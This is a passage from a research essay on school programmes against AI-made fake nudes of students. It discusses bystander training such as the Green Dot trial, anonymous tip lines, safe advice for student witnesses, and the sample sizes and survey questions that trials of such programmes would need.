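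Messages may work better when they reach people at the moment they are about to act. An Australian experiment by Prichard and colleagues, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), tested such messages on young men trying to visit a decoy site that offered free pornography in return for sexual images of women. Men who saw a warning on the way were less likely to continue than men who saw none.

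The men were adults and the images were supposed to be real, so the result may not carry over to a 14-year-old with a nudify app. But the study measured what people did instead of asking them, which few school trials have done. The result also suggests that search engines and app stores could show a similar warning to anyone looking for these tools, including students whom a classroom lesson had not persuaded.

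### Could a lesson advertise the apps?

Some teachers and parents may worry that a lesson on fake nudes will give students the idea. This objection is serious because the students who would not otherwise make one far outnumber those who would. Suppose 20 students in a school of 1,000 would make a fake nude without the lesson. If the lesson dissuades one in ten of them, there are two fewer makers. But if it also tempts two of the other 980 students, or about 0.2%, the total number of makers stays the same. An ordinary school survey could not detect an effect that small.

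The risk is probably low for older students. The tools are already advertised on social media, and 44% of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had seen AI sexual content. A student likely to make an image out of curiosity has probably heard that it is possible. The risk is greater for 11- and 12-year-olds, who may first hear of it in the lesson.

Research on suicide prevention offers a rough parallel, since schools had the same fear about raising that subject. In 2005 Gould and colleagues published a trial in which half of 2,342 students in New York State answered questions about suicide in a screening survey. Afterwards, these students were no more distressed and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others. But guidelines for journalists advise against describing methods of suicide, because detailed coverage can lead to imitation. Schools could likewise discuss the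 abuse and its consequences without naming an app, showing one or explaining how students find them.

Lessons could also backfire by making the behaviour seem normal. If a teacher says that fake nudes are spreading through schools everywhere, a boy may conclude that most of his classmates see nothing wrong with them. It would be more accurate to say that very few of the young people in Thorn's survey had made one and that most thought such images were harmful. The strongest effects in the Inter-American Development Bank's review came from programmes that changed what students believed their peers approved of, so these two facts may be more persuasive than a warning.

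School programmes may also make potential victims feel less safe. After two years, students in Learning Together schools were more likely than those in comparison schools to say they did not feel safe at school (odds ratio 1.39 overall, 1.74 among girls). The difference had disappeared a year later and may have been chance, but the researchers think the programme's focus on bullying could have made students more aware of danger. Girls who are taught that anyone with a photograph of them can make a fake nude could also feel less safe, particularly if they are not told who at school will help.

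## Do students who see a fake image step in or tell an adult?

Students who receive a fake nude in a group chat largely decide what happens next, since they can forward it, ignore it, object or tell an adult. Training makes students more willing to help and seems to make them step in more often for a few months. In one large trial, sexual violence also fell. But nobody seems to have tested whether training makes students more likely to report a fake nude.

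### Whom victims tell

Of the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, 57% had told someone offline, such as a parent, a friend, the school or the police. That share was 76% among the 45 victims aged 13 to 17 but 32% among the 37 aged 18 to 20. About one in six had sought no help, not even by blocking the person online, and nearly all of them were aged 18 to 20.

Thorn also asked young people who had not been victims what they would do.

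| Response | Ages 13–17: non-victims who said they would | Ages 13–17: victims who did | Ages 18–20: non-victims who said they would | Ages 18–20: victims who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 72% | 48% | 44% | 15% |
| Report the person to the police | 51% | 30% | 58% | 11% |
| Report the person to the school | 45% | 34% | 37% | 10% |
| Tell friends they know offline | 24% | 37% | 31% | 5% |

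Teenage victims told friends more often than non-victims predicted they themselves would, but told every kind of adult less often. A school may therefore learn of an image only if a friend knows what to do next. These gaps do not prove that being victimized makes teenagers less willing to tell adults, because the two groups are different people and victims may have trusted adults less to begin with. There were also only 45 teenage victims, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of up to about 15 points.

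Many children keep other sexual experiences online to themselves too. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17. One in five of those who had had an online sexual interaction, such as a sexual message or a request for nudes, told nobody. Only 46% sought help offline, and 15% asked an AI tool for advice. Fear of shame and judgement was a more common reason for silence than in earlier years.

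### Why witnesses stay silent

There is less evidence on witnesses. In spring 2024 the consulting firm Human Factor surveyed more than 1,000 American students, parents and educators, according to a *Wall Street Journal* column that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Students said they would not report a fake nude in a group chat because they feared getting into trouble. They would confront the maker only if they knew that person well. These answers show one motive for staying silent, but the column does not report how many students gave them.

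Two-thirds of the students also said they would probably assume a realistic picture was real, especially if they thought the person in it was the type to share nudes. Only a third said they would ask the person. A witness who believes a girl took the picture herself may blame her, or think that reporting it would get her into trouble.

Many students also do not know whom to tell. In 2024, Laird and colleagues found that only 15% of high-school students had heard from their school whom to tell about a fake nude. Just 13% of teachers said their training had covered whom to tell when a student receives or sees one. Students doubt that adults will handle a report well. Only 37% thought their school had an effective way to help victims, and only 29% of LGBTQ students thought so. Schools could quickly tell students where to report, but students' trust depends on how schools have treated earlier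 victims.

### How bystander training should work

Most bystander programmes build on work by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied why people fail to help in emergencies. *Efficacy of a bystander intervention for preventing dating violence in Brazilian adolescents* sets out their five steps to helping. A bystander has to notice that something is happening, see it as an emergency, feel responsible, decide what to do and then do it. A bystander can stop at any step, so a student who says nothing may still have understood that the image was abusive.

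*Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) reviewed 27 studies of programmes for school and college students, 21 of them randomised trials. The outcomes measured closely match the five steps. The table gives the average benefit one to four months after training and applies each step to a fake nude.

| Step | Benefit in SD (95% interval) | With a fake nude in a group chat |
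|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.19) | The picture arrives on the student's own phone |
| See that someone needs help | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.55) | The student has to see abuse, where others see a joke |
| Feel responsible | 0.32 (0.04 to 0.61) | The student has to stop assuming that someone else will report it |
| Know what to do | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.83) | The student needs the name of an adult and has to know not to copy the image |
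| Act | Clear benefit, which was no longer clear after six months | The student tells the adult |

The pattern is encouraging because the step on which training has no clear effect is the one that a group chat makes easy. But the first three results come from three studies each, and the fourth comes from a single study. Many of the questions were about situations at parties and bars, such as seeing someone lead a drunk classmate away.

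### Willingness, action and the amount of abuse

A training programme can make students more willing to intervene without making them do so more often, and intervening more often does not necessarily reduce abuse. Kettrey and colleagues found that one to four months after training, students had stronger intentions to intervene and reported intervening more often. The effect on reported intervening was no longer statistically significant at six months. Training had no significant effect on whether participants committed sexual assault themselves. The effect on intervening did not clearly depend on age, which gives some support for using these programmes in schools.

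Anti-bullying programmes increased bystander intervention by 0.20 SD across 12 studies, according to CrimeSolutions' summary of a 2012 review by Polanin, Espelage and Pigott. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The programmes did not increase bystanders' empathy for victims, so students may step in because they know what others expect of them. In playground observations by Craig and colleagues, bystanders who intervened for a victim stopped the bullying more than half the time.

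The newer review by Bezerra and colleagues is less favourable on telling an adult, the behaviour that matters most for fake nudes. Bystander programmes made no clear difference to it (an average change of −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.37), but this result comes from only two studies with 827 students, so the question remains open. The programmes also made no clear difference to defending victims, yet the share of students who bullied others fell by 25%. Perhaps the lessons changed the bullies directly, or the studies of helping were too small to detect an improvement.

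### Green Dot in Kentucky

The largest trial of bystander training in schools found less abuse. In *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence*, Coker, Bush and colleagues (2017) tested a programme called Green Dot in 26 Kentucky high schools. They paired two similar schools in each of 13 regions and randomly chose one for the programme. Students in all the schools answered an anonymous survey in spring 2010, before the programme began, and in each of the next four years, returning 89,707 questionnaires in total.

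In Green Dot, staff from rape crisis centres gave students a 50-minute talk every year. They also gave about five hours of training to a smaller group of students whom others respected or copied, hoping that new habits would spread from this group to everyone else. School staff helped choose the group. Green Dot teaches three ways to respond to a risky situation: act directly, distract the people involved, or get someone else to help. In a typical year, 8–13% of students had the longer training and about half remembered hearing a talk.

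The main outcome was sexual violence, defined as sex obtained through pressure, force, alcohol or drugs. The table shows the share of students who reported it in the previous 12 months.

| Survey | Had committed it: Green Dot vs comparison | Had experienced it: Green Dot vs comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 7.0% vs 7.3% | 17.3% vs 18.3% |
| Year 1 | 7.4% vs 6.6% | 17.4% vs 16.5% |
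| Year 2 | 7.2% vs 7.7% | 16.4% vs 17.9% |
| Year 3 | 5.3% vs 6.3% | 13.4% vs 15.4% |
| Year 4 | 5.0% vs 6.3% | 13.2% vs 14.9% |

By the fourth year, the share of perpetrators was 21% lower in Green Dot schools, with an interval from 6% to 33%. A school of 1,000 would have about 13 fewer perpetrators and 17 fewer victims. Coker and colleagues had expected a delay because habits take time to spread through a school. The main benefit of Coaching Boys into Men was also delayed, appearing after a year.

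The Green Dot result does not necessarily contradict Kettrey and colleagues, who looked at whether trained students committed fewer assaults themselves. Green Dot could reduce abuse across a whole school if trained students stopped others from committing it. It also ran for four years, much longer than the follow-up in most bystander studies.

Sexual harassment, which is closer to fake nudes, fell less reliably. Students in Green Dot schools reported experiencing about 25% fewer incidents than those in comparison schools in Year 3, but only 9% fewer in Year 4, and the Year 4 difference could be due to chance. Coker and colleagues found a statistically clear fall in perpetration of sexual violence among girls but not boys. But the Year 4 estimates were fairly close (27% lower for girls and 17% lower for boys), so the trial does not show that the programme fails with boys.

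Coker and colleagues emphasise that the average Green Dot school had 120 fewer acts of sexual violence in Year 3. That figure is less trustworthy than the percentages. Students in the comparison schools who admitted any violence reported roughly eight incidents each on average, so a few students who ticked "ten or more" could change a school's total a lot. Students in Green Dot schools may also have become less willing to admit to violence. But fewer students reported being victims too, and victims had less reason to hide it.

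Bush, Coker and colleagues (2019), in *Do Violence Acceptance and Bystander Actions Explain the Effects of Green Dot*, tried to find out why violence fell. They checked how far the gap between the two groups of schools shrank after they adjusted for students' attitudes and for how often students stepped in. They concluded that attitudes mattered more, because only that adjustment made the programme's overall effect statistically unclear. In Year 3, though, both adjustments shrank the gap by about the same amount, from 121 incidents to 72 for attitudes and 68 for stepping in. By Year 4, students in Green Dot schools no longer stepped in more often than others, perhaps because there was less violence to interrupt or because the habit had faded.

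Another school might not get the same results. The programme's developer trained the rape crisis staff for four days and helped review recordings of their sessions, and the schools paid nothing. According to *Bystander Programs*, a critical article on such training, a full course of Green Dot seems to work better than a single talk, which is a reason to doubt that one assembly on fake nudes would do much.

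### Anonymous tip lines

A student afraid to be seen talking to a teacher could send an anonymous tip instead. About half of American public middle and high schools had a tip line by 2019, according to a national survey by Michael Planty and colleagues. One of the best-known systems is Say Something, from the charity Sandy Hook Promise. Students learn to recognise warning signs of violence or self-harm and send tips to a crisis centre, which alerts the school or the police.

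In 2022, Hsing-Fang Hsieh and colleagues published a cluster randomised trial of Say Something in 19 middle schools. The results favoured the programme on students' exposure to violence and their attitudes to reporting. But the programme combined a tip line with training and focused on threats rather than sexual images. Researchers running such a trial also cannot simply compare the number of tips, because schools without a tip line have none to count.

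Trust in adults probably matters as much as the technology. In 2009, Amy Syvertsen and colleagues asked 1,933 teenagers what they would do if a classmate planned something dangerous. Those who viewed their school more favorably were more willing to tell a teacher or the principal. The situation was hypothetical, but the finding fits the doubts students expressed to Laird and colleagues.

A tip line helps only if someone acts on the tips. Lancaster Country Day School allegedly failed to act on a tip that came through Safe2Say Something, Pennsylvania's version of the system. Many tip lines also let students attach pictures, which is useful for reporting a threatening message but dangerous when the picture is a fake nude of a classmate. Schools that use a tip line should tell students to describe such an image instead of attaching it.

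### Many witnesses, each alone with a phone

Green Dot teaches students to step in on the spot. A student at a party can distract someone or fetch a friend before an assault happens. By the time a fake nude arrives in a group chat, part of the harm has already happened, and a student who objects cannot take back the copies.

The number of witnesses may also discourage each of them from acting. In a 1968 experiment, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms until one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the person's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A group chat is similar because everyone knows that others have seen the picture, but nobody can see whether anyone has reported it.

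An adult needs to hear from only one student, so a small change in students' behaviour could make a report noticeably more likely. Suppose 30 students receive an image and each has a 5% chance of telling an adult. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Training that raised each student's chance to 7% would raise that figure to about 89%. Friends influence each other, so the real figures would probably be lower.

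The same arithmetic makes it hard to stop the image from spreading. If each of the 30 students has a 5% chance of forwarding it, the chance that at least one will is also 79%. Cutting each student's chance to 3% would only lower that to 60%. Bystander training is therefore more likely to speed up help than to contain an image, although fewer forwards would still mean fewer people seeing it.

### What to tell students

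The usual advice to save the evidence is legally risky. A fake nude of a minor can count as child sexual abuse material, so a student who keeps a copy to show a teacher may be committing an offence. Some messaging apps also save incoming pictures automatically. Under American federal law, a person has a defence if they had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. Under British government guidance, school staff should not view or copy the images, or ask a student to delete them.

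Thorn advises parents to save messages, usernames and images where possible, without sharing them. Schools should leave images out of that advice when they talk to witnesses. A safe instruction would be:

- Do not forward, save or screenshot the image, and do not show it to anyone, including the adult you tell.
- Tell a named member of staff the same day whom it shows, who sent it and in which chat.
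- Ask that person what to do with any copy on your phone. Staff should get the answer from the police.
- Support the person in the image if you know them, but do not send it to them.

This asks students to get help from someone else rather than confront anyone, which seems wise given the earlier evidence linking formal peer roles to more victimisation. A school should also promise not to punish students for receiving an image or reporting it late, and tell them that it cannot promise what the police will do.

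Students who forwarded the image before reporting it are a harder case. Leniency would probably bring in more reports, but the victim may reasonably feel that the school has excused part of the abuse. A school could reduce the penalty for students who report and still require them to name everyone who received the image.

### When more reports are good news

If training works, reports may rise while abuse falls. Suppose a school has 20 incidents a year and students report a quarter of them, or five, to adults. After the training, there are 16 incidents and students report half, or eight. Reports have risen by 60% while abuse has fallen by 20%, so a head teacher who looked only at the school's records would think the training had failed.

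A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. If reports drop from five to three, incidents may have fallen from 20 to 12, with adults still learning of a quarter of them. Or there may still be 20 incidents, with students reporting only 15% of them because the last report went badly for the victim. To tell these apart, a school needs to ask students in an anonymous survey what happened and, separately, whether anyone told an adult.

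Students can answer anonymous surveys without the fear that comes with reporting to a teacher, but training can still change their answers. In Green Dot's first year, students in the programme schools reported committing 89 more incidents of sexual violence per school than students in comparison schools. Bush and colleagues say this was not surprising, because the talks aimed to help students recognise violence. Researchers gave the same explanation for the rise in reported harassment in the Shifting Boundaries trial.

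This explains only part of the Green Dot result. The share of students who admitted sexual violence rose by 0.4 percentage points in the programme schools but fell by about 0.7 points in the comparison schools, where nobody had heard the talks. Most of the gap that year therefore came from the comparison schools, perhaps by chance. The talks also continued every year, so any effect of awareness should have kept pushing reports up. The later fall is more convincing as a result, and it is a reason not to judge a programme on its first survey.

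## How large a trial on fake sexual images would have to be, and what it should measure

If a school programme persuaded one in five of the students who would otherwise have made a fake nude not to do so, a trial would need about 520 schools to have a good chance of detecting the effect. That is more than four times as many as the UK trial of KiVa. It would need so many because few students make these images. It would need far fewer if it measured something more common, such as whether students had seen a fake of someone they know.

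### The calculation

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, at the 5% significance level. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard formula gives the number of students needed in each arm (the programme group or the comparison group):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the share of students who make a fake nude without the programme and p₁ is the share who do so with it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If p₀ is 2%, as in Thorn's survey, a fall of a fifth makes p₁ 1.6%:

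- The part in square brackets is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.016 × 0.984, or about 0.0353.
- The difference squared is 0.004², or 0.000016.
- The squared sum in front is about 7.85, so n is 7.85 × 0.0353 ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 students.

That would be enough if researchers could assign students individually. Because they assign whole schools, they have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of students per school and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that lies between schools. With 200 students per school and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99. Each arm then needs about 51,800 students, or 260 schools.

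For a fall in ordinary bullying from 20% to 16%, the same formula gives about 1,440 students per arm, which rises to 4,320 students, or 22 schools, after the adjustment for schools. Before that adjustment, both trials need roughly 300 cases in the comparison group, but finding 300 students who made fake nudes requires 12 times as many students as finding 300 who bullied in ordinary ways.

Recruiting 520 schools would be very hard. *The London Sexual Violence programme to improve attitudes towards harmful behaviours* (Humphrey, Deakin and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier trials in English secondary schools, in which 8% to 20% of the schools approached took part. At those rates, researchers would have to approach between 2,600 and 6,500 schools.

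### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Schools per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 260 |
| 1% of students make images, not 2% | 524 |
| The programme halves the number of makers | 35 |
| The programme cuts the number by a tenth | 1,094 |
| ICC of 0 | 87 |
| ICC of 0.05 | 950 |
| 1,000 students per school | 191 |
| 90% power | 348 |
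| 3% of students answer yes or no at random | 490 |

The 1% row may be the most realistic. Thorn found that 1% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had ever made such an image. A trial has to ask about the period since the programme began, because the lessons can't prevent images made before then, and fewer students will have made one in a single year.

Surveying more students in each school helps little. The trial would need 174 schools per arm even if each had an unlimited number of students, because surveying more students in one school doesn't reveal how much schools differ from each other.

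The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the biggest unknown. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. *Intraclass correlation values for adolescent health outcomes in secondary schools* (Shackleton, Hale and colleagues, 2016) gives estimates from 21 European countries, but nobody seems to have published an ICC for fake sexual images.

Clustering could make victims harder to study than makers, even though victims are more common. In a newer Thorn survey, 4% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them, according to Education Week (2026). Suppose 2% of students are victims in nine schools out of ten and 22% in the tenth, where a few boys have targeted 44 of 200 students. The overall rate is 4%, but the ICC is about 0.09, so detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate would take about 840 schools per arm.

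### The trials closest to the subject

No registered trial appears to list AI-made sexual images as an outcome. In the closest one, a British trial, Barton-Crosby, Duysak and colleagues (2023, *Send Me a Pic?*) planned to test four 45-minute lessons that the National Crime Agency wrote about abuse involving nude images. The researchers recruited schools in 2023 and again in 2024 (NatCen, *Evaluation of Send Me a Pic?*), but they do not seem to have published results.

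Three other trials cover sexual harassment or dating violence. Humphrey and colleagues are testing four classroom sessions in London, one on sexual images that young people produce. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of Equally Safe At School (ESAS)* (2023) gives the design of the Scottish whole-school trial, and ANZCTR's *The respectED Study* (2025) describes an Australian trial of five cartoon-based lessons on relationships and consent.

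| Trial | Planned size | Main outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Me a Pic?, England | At least 60 schools, about 5,400 students aged 12–14 | Knowledge of how to respond to abuse with nude images | Recruited in 2023 and 2024 |
| London Sexual Violence Programme | 64 schools, 12,800 students aged 13–14 | Attitudes to abuse in relationships | First schools due to be randomised in December 2026 |
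| Equally Safe at School, Scotland | 36 schools, students aged about 13, 15 and 17 | Experience of sexual harassment at school | Due to end in September 2026 |
| respectED, Australia | 24 schools, 1,680 students aged 14–16 | Attitudes, and abuse by a partner in person and online | Last survey planned for July 2026 |

The Scottish and Australian trials do measure behaviour, but their questions would miss many fake nudes. The Scottish questions on perpetration cover only acts at school or on the way to or from it, and the Australian ones cover only abuse between partners.

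The London researchers decided against measuring perpetration and victimisation. So few students would report either that the trial would need a very large sample, and every student who disclosed an assault in the survey would need a safeguarding response. The first reason is sound. If the London trial asked about making fake nudes, its expected analysis sample of 9,000 students would be large enough to detect only a fall of more than half, assuming a starting rate of 2% and an ICC of 0.01.

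### Outcomes that an ordinary trial could detect

The next table applies the formula to more common outcomes, again assuming a one-fifth reduction and 200 students per school. The last three rates come from Common Sense Media.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Schools per arm, ICC 0.01 | Schools per arm, ICC 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a fake nude of someone else | 2% | 260 | 950 |
| Someone made a fake nude of them | 4% | 128 | 466 |
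| Saw AI sexual content showing a friend, peer or other acquaintance | About 8% | 62 | 225 |
| Shared AI sexual content of any subject | 9% | 54 | 198 |
| Saw AI sexual content of any subject | 44% | 8 | 27 |

The last outcome needs the fewest schools but is a poor choice. Most teenagers who have seen such content came across it by accident, often in social media feeds, which a school programme has little influence over. Whether students have seen a fake of someone they know is a better measure because it depends on what students at the school make and share. The higher ICC is probably more realistic for this measure, since one image can reach half a year group.

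Researchers should count those who forward images as a share of all students, not just of those who received one. If a programme stops the most careless students from receiving an image, the recipients in the two trial groups will differ, and comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment.

The share of witnesses who tell an adult is still worth reporting, because a good programme could change it a lot. Suppose 16 of the 200 students surveyed in each school have seen a fake of someone they know, and the programme raises the share of these witnesses who tell an adult from 20% to 40%. With an ICC between 0.05 and 0.2, the trial would need only 9 to 20 schools per arm. Researchers would have to check that the programme had not changed who saw the images. They should also ask about telling an adult separately from the abuse, because reports can rise even when abuse falls.

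A trial could also measure how well schools handle cases. Staff could record when they first heard of an image, when someone asked the platform to remove it, and when an adult first spoke to the victim. But many schools would have no case during the trial, and schools that encourage reporting would record a larger number of minor cases. Researchers could avoid both problems with a drill, in which they give every school the same fictional report and record what staff do within a day. If the share of schools that offered the victim support that day rose from 40% to 80%, about 20 schools per arm would be enough to show it. A school that fails the drill would probably handle a real case badly too, though passing does not prove that it would handle one well.

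### Why attitudes are a poor substitute

The London trial's main outcome is a score based on students' responses to 48 statements about abuse, including one on whether it is all right to pretend to like someone online to get nude pictures. Humphrey and colleagues defend this choice by citing studies in which attitudes predicted later dating violence. But students who already disapprove of violence may differ from others in many other ways, so changing attitudes in class may not change behaviour, and in programmes on gender-based violence it did not always do so.

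Fake nudes also leave less room for improvement, because most young people already say that these images harm the person shown. And students who have just had the lessons know which answer their teachers want. The *Send Me a Pic?* trial has a related weakness. Students earn up to 23 points for choosing suitable responses in five invented situations, and the National Crime Agency, which wrote the lessons, decided which responses were suitable. In the pilot, victim-blaming fell but no other outcome clearly changed.

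The London researchers plan a more demanding test later, tracking their former students in police records up to age 25. This avoids relying on students, who may give the expected answer. But most fake nudes never reach the police, so police records would be a poor measure of them.

### Sharing questions and drawing lots

Adding a question to an existing trial costs far less than starting a new one. The London trial surveys its first students again in autumn 2027 and a second group of schools joins that year, so there is still time to add a question. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the question can be useful in the last survey even if it was missing from the first. Schools will allow such questions, as an Australian evaluation of AI workshops shows. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports that, before the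 workshops, 7.3% of students said they had created a deepfake and 18.5% said they had shared one, though these figures include harmless deepfakes.

Pooling results would help if trials worded their questions the same way. The Scottish, Australian and London trials and the Norwegian trial on sexual harassment included 162 schools in total. With 200 students from each school, they could together have detected a fall of roughly a third, from 2% to about 1.3%, which none of them could have detected alone. Because the programmes differ, a pooled result would show whether this kind of teaching works on average, but not which programme to buy.

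School districts and governments could also learn from changes they already plan to make. If a district wants all its schools to have a reporting procedure for fake nudes, it can draw lots to decide which schools start each term. *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the sample-size calculations for this kind of staggered start. Comparing schools within the same term matters because a new app or law could change the amount of abuse everywhere at once. Where politicians have already chosen the dates, difference-in-differences is the next best option, but it would need larger surveys than the existing ones.

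### Asking students about illegal acts

Small changes in a survey can affect the results more than the size of the sample does. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025, and 55.3% said they had made an image with a nudify tool. Thorn had found 2% a few months earlier. Much of the gap arises because Steel counted images that teenagers made of themselves. But self-made images cannot explain why 36.3% said someone had made an image of them without consent, compared with 6% in Thorn's survey.

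Some of Steel's respondents may have answered carelessly despite the checks. The five answer options ran from "never" to "on a regular basis", and four of them counted as a yes, so anyone who clicked at random had an 80% chance of counting as a yes. The sample was also unusual, since only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed. With Steel's rate for making images, the formula would give five schools per arm instead of 260. Researchers therefore need to test their questions in a few schools before deciding how many to recruit.

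Anonymity makes honest answers more likely and removes most of the legal risk. If a survey is linked to names, a student who admits making a fake nude of a classmate has confessed to a crime, and the researchers may have to report it. In the US, a federal Certificate of Confidentiality protects research records from most court demands, but it does not override state laws on reporting child abuse. Steel kept no network addresses, left out free-text boxes where teenagers might identify themselves, and gave them links to counselling. A trial can collect anonymous answers in the same way, because it compares schools and doesn't need to follow each student.

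Nobody can follow up when a student discloses abuse in an anonymous survey, so the questionnaire should say this at the start and name an adult at school who can help. Researchers should also avoid giving schools their own results for rare acts, because a head teacher who learns that two boys in a year group admitted making fakes might try to find out who they were.

Stronger ways of hiding individual answers are impractical for such a rare act. In one, each student secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no single yes proves anything. But random variation in the coin tosses would obscure the few real cases, so the trial would need about 980,000 students per arm, even before adjusting for schools.

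Survey questions should not teach students about the apps. In Steel's questionnaire, 13-year-olds read an explanation of what nudification tools do, which some of them may not have known. A question can describe the picture instead: "Since September, has anyone shown or sent you a fake sexual picture of a student at this school?" Barton-Crosby and colleagues first tested their questions on ten pupils aged 12 to 14. A similar test would also show whether students understand "fake" and "sexual" as the researchers intend. Focus groups such as those in *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, with students and teachers from eight English secondary schools, can help researchers find the words students use. Questions about making images could wait until the final survey, so that researchers don't introduce the idea to any student before the programme begins.
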